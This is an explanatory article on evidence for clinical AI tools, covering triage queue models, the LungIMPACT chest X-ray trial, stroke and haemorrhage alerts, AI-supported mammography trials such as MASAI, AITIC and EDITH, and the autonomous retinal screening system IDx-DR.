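The time saved also depends on the algorithm's accuracy. AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm can triage head CT exams for urgent review* describes an early algorithm whose developers thought it could alert physicians to 50% of critical cases with a false alarm rate of 21%. If that rate means 21% of non-critical scans, the algorithm would save ill patients an average of 4.8 minutes instead of 12.5 at nine scans per hour, and the half it missed would wait over 4 minutes longer than without it. Software that flagged every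 scan or none would save no time, so the best threshold lies in between.

Waiting times also depend on whether radiologists stop reading one scan when a flagged one arrives. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that radiologists may prefer to finish the scan in front of them. In the example, flagged scans then wait 4.3 minutes on average and unflagged ones 17.3, so ill patients wait 5.6 minutes instead of the 2.5 they would wait with interruptions.

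Thompson and colleagues also modelled a department with two radiologists, where triage saved less time. In another scenario, doctors could demand an immediate reading of emergency scans, and the time saved for the remaining ill patients hardly changed, even when half of all scans were emergencies. However, the patients who look sickest may already be among those emergencies, and triage software can't move them further forward.

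The model also shows how much a shared queue can bias a trial that randomizes patients. Suppose researchers hide the flags for a random half of patients at nine scans per hour. Ill patients whose flags are visible wait 2.0 minutes on average, and ill patients in the control arm wait 16.4. The trial would measure a saving of 14.5 minutes, but installing the software for everyone would save only 12.5. The difference arises because control patients are delayed and because patients in the tool arm compete with fewer flagged scans than they would if all flags were visible.

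### Urgent conditions the software does not look for

Some patients on a real list of head scans have urgent conditions that the software isn't designed to detect. They usually go unflagged and wait longer, as healthy patients do. Mastrianni and colleagues, also at the FDA, extended QuCAD, the software that simulates Thompson and colleagues' model, to study this problem. The new version, multi-QuCAD, can simulate several diseases and triage tools in one queue.

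Mastrianni and colleagues' most realistic example includes three conditions: a blocked large artery, a subdural haemorrhage (a bleed between the brain and its outer covering) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed into the fluid-filled space around the brain, often from a burst artery). The hospital has a triage tool for each of the first two but none for the third. They gave each tool the average accuracy of 12 FDA-cleared products and assumed that a scan takes 30 minutes to read on average. Patients with the first two conditions waited less, but those with a subarachnoid haemorrhage waited considerably longer.

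The formulas above give a rough estimate of how much longer patients wait if the software doesn't target their condition. With these inputs and a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, all patients wait 120 minutes on average without software. With both tools on, patients with a blocked artery wait about 18 minutes and those with a subdural haemorrhage about 16, but those with a subarachnoid haemorrhage wait about 144. A study of only the two targeted conditions would show waits falling by more than 100 minutes and miss the 24-minute delay for the third group. All these times scale with the reading time, so if reads took 5 minutes, the delay would be 4 minutes.

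The hospital could rank the flags, so that a suspected blocked artery is read before a suspected subdural haemorrhage. Compared with unranked flags, this saves more time for patients with a blocked artery and less for those with a subdural haemorrhage. Patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage wait about as long either way, but they can benefit if the subdural tool raises more false alarms, because it flags some of their scans by mistake and moves them up the queue.

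Mastrianni and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations, and most results agreed to within 10%. The simulations share the formulas' main assumptions, so this agreement doesn't show that real patients would wait as long as predicted. The researchers say real-world data have validated the original one-disease model, but not yet the version with several tools.

### LungIMPACT: faster reports without faster diagnosis

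The queue model covers only the time until a radiologist reads the scan. To estimate how shorter waits affect health, Thompson and colleagues used an estimate from stroke trials that for every 15 minutes sooner treatment starts, 3.9% of patients end up with less disability. This assumes that when a scan is read 15 minutes sooner, treatment also starts 15 minutes sooner. LungIMPACT, the British trial of prioritized chest X-rays, tested a similar assumption for lung cancer.

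*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 adults. General practitioners had requested the X-rays at five hospital trusts in the English National Health Service (NHS) between July 2023 and December 2024. A commercial program called qXR analysed every image, and the radiologist or radiographer writing the report could always see its marks. Each site randomized whole weekdays, and on half of them the program also notified staff of abnormal X-rays so that they could report them immediately. The two arms therefore differed only in prioritization.

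| Median time from X-ray | With prioritization | Without prioritization |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| To CT, all patients who had one | 53 days | 53 days |
| To CT, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

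Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly. The median time to CT is longer than the median time to diagnosis because it includes everyone who later had a CT, often for an unrelated reason, whereas only 558 people were diagnosed with lung cancer.

The 13 hours saved are about 1% of the 46 days from X-ray to diagnosis. Even if none of the saved time had been lost later, patients would have been diagnosed only about half a day sooner. Woznitza and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a reduction of 10 days.

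The conclusion that prioritization had no impact on time to diagnosis is a little stronger than the data support. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, or roughly a week either way. A report that arrives 13 hours sooner could occasionally save several days, for example by getting a patient onto the list for a weekly meeting of cancer specialists. But this seems unlikely to happen often enough to bring the typical diagnosis forward by a week.

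Prioritization may have led more patients to have a CT within 14 days. In the published counts, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had one on days with prioritization, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) on other days, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. Comparing waiting times among patients who had a CT within 14 days can't detect this difference, because it leaves out the patients who didn't have one. However, the researchers did not plan to compare these counts, and the extra scans did not lead to more cancer diagnoses (269 with prioritization and 289 without).

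Randomizing by day may also have exaggerated the 13-hour saving. X-rays often waited about two days for a report, so a department with a single list would have had X-rays from several days on it. A flagged X-ray from a prioritization day could then move ahead of X-rays from an ordinary day, delaying reports in the control arm. If so, the true saving was smaller, and a large effect on diagnosis is even less likely.

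### Why the saved hours did not reach patients

Nick Woznitza said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". A patient has to hear the result, get a CT appointment and see a specialist, and then specialists have to meet to discuss the case. NHS guidance calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 477 patients had a CT within 72 hours and 172 on the same day, split almost equally between the two arms.

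An earlier trial shows what can happen when hospitals change those later steps as well. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes radioX, a trial in which radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients straight to a same-day CT. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, without any AI. Only 49 patients had lung cancer, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, but an immediate report can clearly do more good if the patient is still in the building and the scanner is free.

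This also makes before-and-after studies of AI triage hard to interpret. Woznitza and colleagues describe an English hospital trust where the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after it introduced AI. In a Scottish service with 68 lung cancer patients, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51. But both services reorganized care at the same time. The Scottish one added a radiologist, administrative staff and someone to guide patients through the system, so the AI may have contributed little or nothing.

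Staff saw the program's marks in both arms of LungIMPACT, so the trial did not test whether hospitals should use AI to read chest X-rays at all. Woznitza and colleagues argue that comparing AI with no AI would probably not show a meaningful difference in time to CT either, but the trial provides no direct evidence for this. They also expect other programs to give similar results, since the one tested already marked about 90% of the X-rays from patients with lung cancer as abnormal. The trial did not test those programs, or automatic booking of a CT after a flag. RADICAL, a study of the same software in Glasgow, may show whether prioritization works better in another health service.

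Some patients might benefit more from decision support than from faster reading. For 53 of the 558 people with lung cancer, the AI marked the X-ray as abnormal but staff reported it as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found an abnormality. Faster reading can't help such patients if the report is still negative. These cases don't show that staff should have trusted the AI, because its mark could have been for something other than the cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors by the staff.

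Acting on every mark would also create a lot of work. The AI and the report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The abstract gives 6,750, but that figure includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.)

### Stroke, where minutes matter

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often remove it with a thin tube threaded through the blood vessels, a procedure called thrombectomy. Brain tissue dies while the patient waits. The time from arrival to the start of the procedure is typically under two hours, so saving even ten minutes usually shortens it by more than a twelfth.

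*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of stroke alerts in four Houston hospitals from January 2021 to February 2022. Viz.ai's software analysed scans of the brain's arteries and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones, usually within 5 minutes. The team could view the images and exchange messages in the same app. The hospitals switched the alerts on one at a time, in random order except that the academic hospital went last.

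Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). This is more than a tenth of the time before treatment, unlike the hours saved in LungIMPACT. Also adjusting for the passage of time barely changed the estimate (11.3 minutes) but widened the interval to 0.5 to 22.1 minutes. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the trial included only four hospitals.

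The trial tested more than a change in reading order. Radiologists, neurologists and the thrombectomy team all got the alert, so they could prepare at the same time instead of calling one another in turn. Staff also knew that colleagues could see how quickly they responded. Any of these changes might account for the time saved, and a hospital that bought the software without the messaging app might not get the same result.

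It is unclear whether the alerts improved patients' recovery. The share who could live independently after 90 days was 42% with the alerts and 32% without them, but the adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. By the estimate Thompson and colleagues used, treating patients 11 minutes sooner would leave about 3% of them less disabled. Detecting a rise in independence from 32% to 35% would take about 3,900 patients in each arm, even if researchers could randomize individual patients.

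Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than saving 11 minutes could plausibly explain. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues could not fully account for the drop. They noted that fewer patients in the later group had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, a main source of blood to the brain, and that fewer had serious bleeding after the procedure. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they may have contributed.

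The trial also included only patients who had a thrombectomy. If the software missed a blockage and the team stood down, the patient might never have had the procedure and so would not appear in the results. The trial is therefore good evidence about how quickly hospitals treat the patients they recognize, but not about whether the alerts cause them to overlook others. It did not measure delays to other patients on the reading list either.

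The trial also excluded patients who arrived from hospitals that can't perform thrombectomy, although AI may save these patients the most time. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* cites findings that such patients spent 77 to 106 fewer minutes at the first hospital after it introduced AI. Other improvements in stroke care over the same period could explain part of this reduction.

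More recent evidence on stroke alerts comes mostly from non-randomized studies. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, compared 84 patients treated at one US centre before it introduced Viz.ai's software in July 2020 with 138 treated afterwards. The time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy was shorter in the later group. But the comparison spans the beginning of the Covid-19 pandemic, and one of the researchers works for Viz.ai. For newer tools that look for blocked arteries on plain CT scans, *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* describes the prospective evidence of better patient outcomes as limited.

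### Brain haemorrhage

Brain bleeds are also urgent, but triage software has not consistently led to faster reports. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* summarizes a study by Savage and colleagues of 9,954 head CTs at one US centre in 2021. The software showed radiologists a pop-up when it detected a possible bleed. The average time to a report was 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 with it, and radiologists were not significantly more accurate with it.

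Savage and colleagues did not randomize, which they acknowledged as a limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Radiologists may have been busier during the months with the software, which could have hidden a real time saving. But there are also good reasons to expect little effect. An emergency doctor who suspects a bleed may already have phoned the radiologist, and a pop-up can't help the radiologist write the report faster once the scan is open.

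Some other before-and-after studies have found faster reporting, with strong gains in overnight emergency work. This fits the queue model, since triage saves the most time when few radiologists are on duty and many scans are waiting. A trial in such a department could test whether patients benefit by randomizing whole nights and measuring how soon patients with a bleed get surgery or a drug to reverse a blood thinner. It would also have to follow patients whose bleeds the software missed and those with other urgent conditions.

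## Screening in which AI decides how many people read an image

Triage software leaves every scan for a radiologist to read. Some breast screening programmes go further and use an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, but breast radiologists are scarce in many countries. If software can pick out the mammograms least likely to show cancer, those might need only one reader or none.

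The amount of work saved depends almost entirely on the rule a screening programme uses to assign readers. Double reading for 100,000 women takes 200,000 readings. If the 90% of mammograms with the lowest scores get one reader and the rest get two, radiologists do 110,000 readings, which is 45% fewer. If the lowest 70% get no reader and the rest get two, they do 60,000, or 70% fewer. Software that assigned scores at random would save just as much work under the same rule, so a trial has to measure how many cancers are missed in the mammograms that get fewer readings.

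### Interval cancers as an endpoint

A woman with a normal screening result gets no further test. She usually feels well, so neither she nor her doctor has reason to doubt the result. A cancer that the screening missed is found only when she notices a lump or goes to a later screening.

Researchers therefore can't calculate sensitivity on the day of screening. Doctors do biopsies on women with suspicious findings, which separates the true alarms from the false ones, but nobody checks the normal results in the same way. Researchers have to wait, search cancer registries for interval cancers among the women with normal results, and then calculate

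sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Measured sensitivity depends on how long cancers are counted after a negative result. RIVM's *National evaluation of breast cancer screening in the Netherlands 2023* (2026) counts those diagnosed within two years or 30 months, while a new British trial will count them for three years. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's software on British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7%. Swedish double reading reached 73.8% with about two years of follow-up. These two figures are not comparable, because two readers find more cancers than one and because longer follow-up adds cancers to the total used to calculate sensitivity.

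Interval cancers can show that a way of reading misses more fast-growing cancers even though its detection rate is higher. Suppose ten women have breast cancer. Five have cancers that grow fast and will cause a lump within a year, and five have cancers that grow so slowly that they may never cause trouble. One way of reading finds four fast cancers and one slow one. Another finds two fast cancers and all five slow ones. The second has the higher detection rate, seven against five, but leaves three women with interval cancers instead of one.

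Even a perfect reader could not prevent every interval cancer, because some grow after the screening. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* estimates that a reader might have seen roughly 20 to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. The interval cancer rate is also a surrogate endpoint if the aim of screening is to prevent deaths. Kristina Lång of Lund University, who led the MASAI trial, called it "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. That is plausible because interval cancers tend to be aggressive, but some women would have the same outcome even if screening had found their cancer earlier.

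### How MASAI worked

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial, which randomized 105,934 women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI arm, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The developer had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score, but only 7.2% of those in the trial got a 10.

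The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists were told to read the image first and turn on the marks at the end. For roughly the top 1% of scores, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They used that exception often, recalling 38.9% of the women in this group.

The researchers showed radiologists the score from the start so that it would influence them. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. The risk is that a lone reader who sees a score of 2 looks less carefully and misses a cancer that the software also missed. The design deliberately uses automation bias, and only a trial with real readers can show whether that does more good than harm.

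The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both arms, rolling a die before each session to decide which arm to read. Anything they learned from the software's marks could have contaminated the control arm.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
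| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI arm and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers counted readings rather than hours, so the time saved could be smaller if a reading with scores and marks takes longer.

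The true gain in detection may also be below 29%. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez reviewed, the gain was about 20% and not quite statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that it later rose because radiologists got better at working with the software, although chance could also explain the rise. They cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI raised detection by only 4–5%, and they think the difference may be due to the software or to how MASAI's radiologists used it. MASAI introduced the marks and the new reading rule together, so a programme that used the score only to drop second readings might not find any extra cancers.

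### Did AI cut interval cancers by 12%?

The primary endpoint was the interval cancer rate, tested for non-inferiority with a 20% margin. At the control arm's rate, this allowed up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported that the rate in the AI arm was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the trial met its margin.

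The trial met the margin narrowly. By the same type of calculation, 84 interval cancers in the AI arm instead of 82 would have put the upper limit at 1.21, and the trial would have failed. Interval cancers are rare, so there are few of them even among 100,000 women. With about 90 in each arm, a method exactly as safe as double reading would meet this margin a little under a quarter of the time.

Many accounts of the trial, including Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, report a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The AI arm did have 11 fewer women with interval cancers, but this is not good evidence that AI caused the reduction. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 70 fewer per 100,000 women to 28 more. If AI made no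 difference, about two in five such trials would still show a gap at least this large (p = 0.41).

In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, Hall (2026) was therefore wrong to write of "significant decreases" in interval cancers. Live Science went further and reported that the trial was the first to show that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients.

The sample-size formula given earlier shows how large a trial would have to be to establish a reduction from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000:

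n = 7.85 × (0.001757 + 0.001548) / (0.00021)² ≈ 590,000 women in each arm.

That is about 11 times the size of MASAI. The trial was designed to test whether programmes could drop most second readings without an unacceptable rise in missed cancers, not to detect such a difference, and its result supports dropping them in programmes like Sweden's. A programme short of radiologists has good reason to adopt the method even if it has no effect on interval cancers. But a health service that counted the 12% when deciding what to pay for the software might be paying for a benefit that doesn't exist.

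The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 millimetres or otherwise more advanced locally (38 against 48), or of the more aggressive molecular types (43 against 59). The last difference, a 27% reduction, is the largest, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% fewer to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, but they are a reason to look at the same types in larger trials.

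The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. If both arms had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI arm would still have been 78.4%, and about two-thirds of the increase would have remained. A method can therefore raise its measured sensitivity by finding harmless cancers, without preventing any interval cancers.

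### Overdiagnosis and deaths

Radiologists in the AI arm found 76 more cancers at screening than those in the control arm, but the AI arm had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, and some may never have caused symptoms. The AI arm may also have included more women with cancer by chance.

The types of cancer found give some support to both optimistic and pessimistic readings. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and these were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI arm had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against 6 in the control arm. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most (100 against 67), and overdiagnosis is more likely in that grade.

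The AI arm also had 21 more cases of DCIS, the abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Twelve of these were high-grade and nine intermediate. Hernström and colleagues find it reassuring that there were no extra low-grade cases, but acknowledge that the intermediate ones could add to overdiagnosis. DCIS rarely causes symptoms, so few cases appear between screenings whether or not radiologists find them, and interval cancers therefore can't show whether the extra cases were overdiagnosed. Allegretto reported in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that sensitivity for DCIS and similar early cancers was about the same in both arms, 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without it.

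If AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI arm, because radiologists have already found them. If the extra cancers were mostly harmless ones that would have stayed undetected, the number should fall little or not at all. Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study the next round and the longer-term number of advanced cancers.

Nobody knows yet whether AI-supported screening prevents more deaths than double reading, and a trial may never show it directly. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quotes University of Cambridge figures that British screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year among 2.1 million women screened, or about 0.6 per 1,000. If AI made screening a tenth more effective, it would prevent one more death for every 16,000 women screened, or about 14 in a trial arm of 220,000.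 That difference would be very hard to tell from chance, so decisions about AI in screening will probably have to depend on interval and advanced cancers.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

For years, researchers have considered leaving some mammograms unread. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* tested the idea on 2,652 stored mammograms from earlier reader studies. Treating AI scores of 1 to 5 as normal would have cut the workload by 47% but left 7% of the mammograms with cancer unread. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* later simulated the approach on 99,489 Norwegian examinations. Treating scores of 1 to 7 as normal would have cut the reading by 71% but missed 21 of the 688 cancers that screening had found (3.1%).

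OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes AITIC, a Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues that tested this approach on women as they came for screening in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. The trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Under the AI strategy, the software labelled examinations with scores of 1 to 7 as normal without a human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Instead of an ordinary mammogram, about 45% of the 31,301 women had tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to show the breast in layers.

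The trial put every examination through both the AI strategy and ordinary double reading instead of randomizing the women, so each woman served as her own control. This paired design needs fewer participants than a randomized trial because both strategies are tested on the same cancers. It also protected the women, since two radiologists read even the examinations that the software had labelled normal.

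The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 64%, from 62,602 to 22,768. It found 228 cancers, against 198 with double reading. But the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which exceeded the trial's limit of a 5% relative increase. The recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points among women who had ordinary mammograms, while recalls and detection hardly changed among those who had tomosynthesis.

The 19,917 examinations that the software labelled normal included 11 (5.6%) of the 198 cancers found by double reading, a somewhat higher share than in the Norwegian simulation. Under the AI strategy alone, these 11 women would have received a normal result. In other women, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that double reading missed, so it detected more cancers in total.

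The paired design can't show what would have happened to these women, because double reading caught their cancers before any could become an interval cancer. For the same reason, the trial could not compare interval cancer rates between the strategies. If all 11 cancers had become interval cancers, the increase would have been 0.35 per 1,000 women, as large as the margin in MASAI. The real increase would probably be smaller, since some of the cancers would have been found at the next screening instead and the 54 extra detections would have prevented some interval cancers. Double reading may also have missed cancers in the examinations left unread under the AI strategy.

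AITIC is therefore good evidence that screening in which radiologists leave some examinations unread can save a great deal of work and still find more cancers in total, but it does not establish that leaving them unread is safe. Establishing safety would take a randomized trial in which radiologists actually leave the examinations unread, with interval cancers as the primary endpoint. A programme that adopted the method first and checked a sample afterwards would learn little, because at Córdoba's rate of one known cancer per 1,800 unread examinations, re-reading a random tenth of the 19,917 would be expected to find only one.

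### EDITH, PRISM and other programmes

MASAI tested one program with one make of mammography machine in a country where radiologists recall few women. Scores may be scaled differently in other programs, and even the same program may need adjusting in a new place. When researchers ran Google's software silently at 12 British sites, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that they had to reset the threshold. With another program or at a new site, a reading rule based on a score of 10 could send far more or far fewer mammograms to a second reader than planned.

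EDITH, a British trial, should provide evidence on several products. The University of Cambridge announced on 23 November 2026 that the trial had begun in Cambridgeshire. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gave May as the planned date of first enrolment. The trial is due to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would test five AI platforms. Each centre is randomly assigned the product it uses.

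Each centre in EDITH randomizes whole clinic days among three arms. The first uses ordinary double reading. In the second, AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first reader may have missed. In the third, as in MASAI, one person reads the mammogram if the AI gives it a low score, and two people read it if the score is high. At least one person reads every mammogram in all three arms, so the trial will not test screening without a human reader.

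EDITH's primary endpoints are the detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will treat one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain and will accept at most two extra recalls per 1,000. They will first analyse the results before the interval cancers are known, so the health service may have to decide whether to adopt AI without knowing whether the extra detections help. With about 220,000 women in each arm, EDITH would need a control-arm rate of about 4.7 interval cancers per 1,000 over three years to reliably detect a 12% fall, and a somewhat higher rate after allowing for clustering by day. MASAI's control rate was 1.76 per 1,000 over about two years. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

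In countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, such as the United States, AI could reduce the number of readings only if some mammograms were not read by any radiologist, which MASAI did not test. Researchers can also study whether AI improves the single radiologist's performance, as older computer-aided detection software was meant to do, with disappointing results.

PRISM, a US trial led by the University of California's Los Angeles and Davis campuses with a $16 million award, addresses that question. Its entry on a trial-finding site, *Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection*, gives a target of 400,000 examinations and lists all six health systems as recruiting. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigns the radiologist to read it with or without AI support. Radiologists therefore can't choose which examinations get AI, and researchers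 can follow how each radiologist's performance changes with experience. But a woman who returns the next year may be randomized again, so many women will have had both kinds of reading, which will make it hard to attribute any later difference in advanced cancers or deaths to the AI.

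## Autonomous systems that give a result without a clinician

An autonomous system gives its result with no clinician reviewing the case. In the Spanish mammography trial, radiologists still read every examination, so the system was not autonomous. In 2018, the FDA authorized an autonomous system called IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina and reports whether a person with diabetes needs to see a specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty and cites the manufacturer's figure that more than 1,000 clinics use it.

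### What changes when nobody reviews the case

When no clinician reviews the result, care is as accurate as the program is on its own. If the program misses 13 of every 100 people with eye disease, those 13 go home with a normal result because no clinician is there to notice the mistake. But there is also no clinician to disregard a correct result, as the clinical officers in Nairobi often did.

Autonomous software also needs a rule for images it can't read. A radiologist with a blurred scan can ask for another one or phone the doctor who ordered it. Software that can only output "disease" or "no disease" might report a blurred image as normal because no damage is visible. The safer default is to refer the patient to a clinician, although a clinic that takes many poor images will then refer many healthy people.

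Responsibility also moves towards the maker. A clinician using decision support still makes the decision and answers for it, but if no clinician sees the case, perhaps nobody at the clinic has made a mistake. IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability for its results by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets similar terms for a pilot of AI prescription renewals. The company is fully responsible for running and monitoring its system, and injured patients can still take legal action against it. Such terms help patients only if somebody discovers the error, and a person with early eye disease may notice nothing for years.

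### Does autonomy call for more evidence or less?

No clinician checks an autonomous system's results, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence. A flaw in the program can recur in every clinic that uses it, so it can harm more patients than one careless doctor. Many clinics will choose an autonomous program because they have no specialist, so there may be nobody on site who could recognize a pattern of errors.

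But autonomous systems are easier to test. With no clinician involved, researchers don't have to measure trust, alert fatigue or loss of skill. They can run the program on each patient and compare its result with the experts' answer. The 2018 study of IDx-DR needed 149 people with eye disease and 682 without it, far fewer than the 10,600 patients in the earlier example of a trial that measures deaths.

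These two arguments are compatible, since a regulator can set a higher standard for a simpler experiment. But the simpler experiment shows only whether the result is correct, and a correct result helps only if the patient takes the test, understands the result and acts on it. A trial of whether an autonomous system helps people therefore has to measure the patient's reaction instead of the clinician's.

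### The 2018 study of IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes can cause to the small blood vessels of the retina, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial tested whether staff at ordinary primary care practices could use the AI system, IDx-DR, to find the people who need a specialist.

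The researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US practices. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes got four hours of training. The program checked the quality of each set of pictures and prompted staff to retake them if it was too poor. After three failed attempts, staff widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried again. The program then reported whether the person had more than mild retinopathy, the level at which guidelines recommend an evaluation for treatment.

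Expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and scanned the layers of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the program's result, and their majority grade was the reference standard. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the study, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and withheld the results from the company until the data were final.

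| IDx-DR's result | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Images too poor to read | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

Among people with readable images, sensitivity was 87.2%, and specificity was 90.7% after correcting for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance and discussed with the FDA. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below its target. To pass the formal test, the program only had to show sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, which it did easily.

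Of the 581 people with a negative IDx-DR result, 25 (4%) had more than mild retinopathy. Their next test would be a year later, if they returned for it. Most of the missed cases were less severe, and IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

Thirty-three people had unreadable images, and 10 of them had the disease, so the clinic's default for such images matters. If it refers all 33 to a specialist, 183 of the 208 people with disease (88%) get a referral, but 23 people without it make an unnecessary visit. If it treats unreadable images as normal, only 173 people with disease (83%) get a referral. Another 40 people had no complete expert grading. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would still have been 80.7%.

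An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on stored images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten percentage points to a stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients.

The study had no control arm, which is reasonable for a study of accuracy because the reference standard gave the correct diagnosis for each participant and a second group would have added little. Benefit was also easier to infer from accuracy than it is for most AI tools. There was already good evidence that finding and treating retinopathy early saves sight. An eye specialist examines everyone the program refers, so a false alarm should lead to a wasted visit rather than unnecessary treatment. The alternative to using the program was also often poor. In three earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists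 who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, and many people with diabetes had no examination at all.

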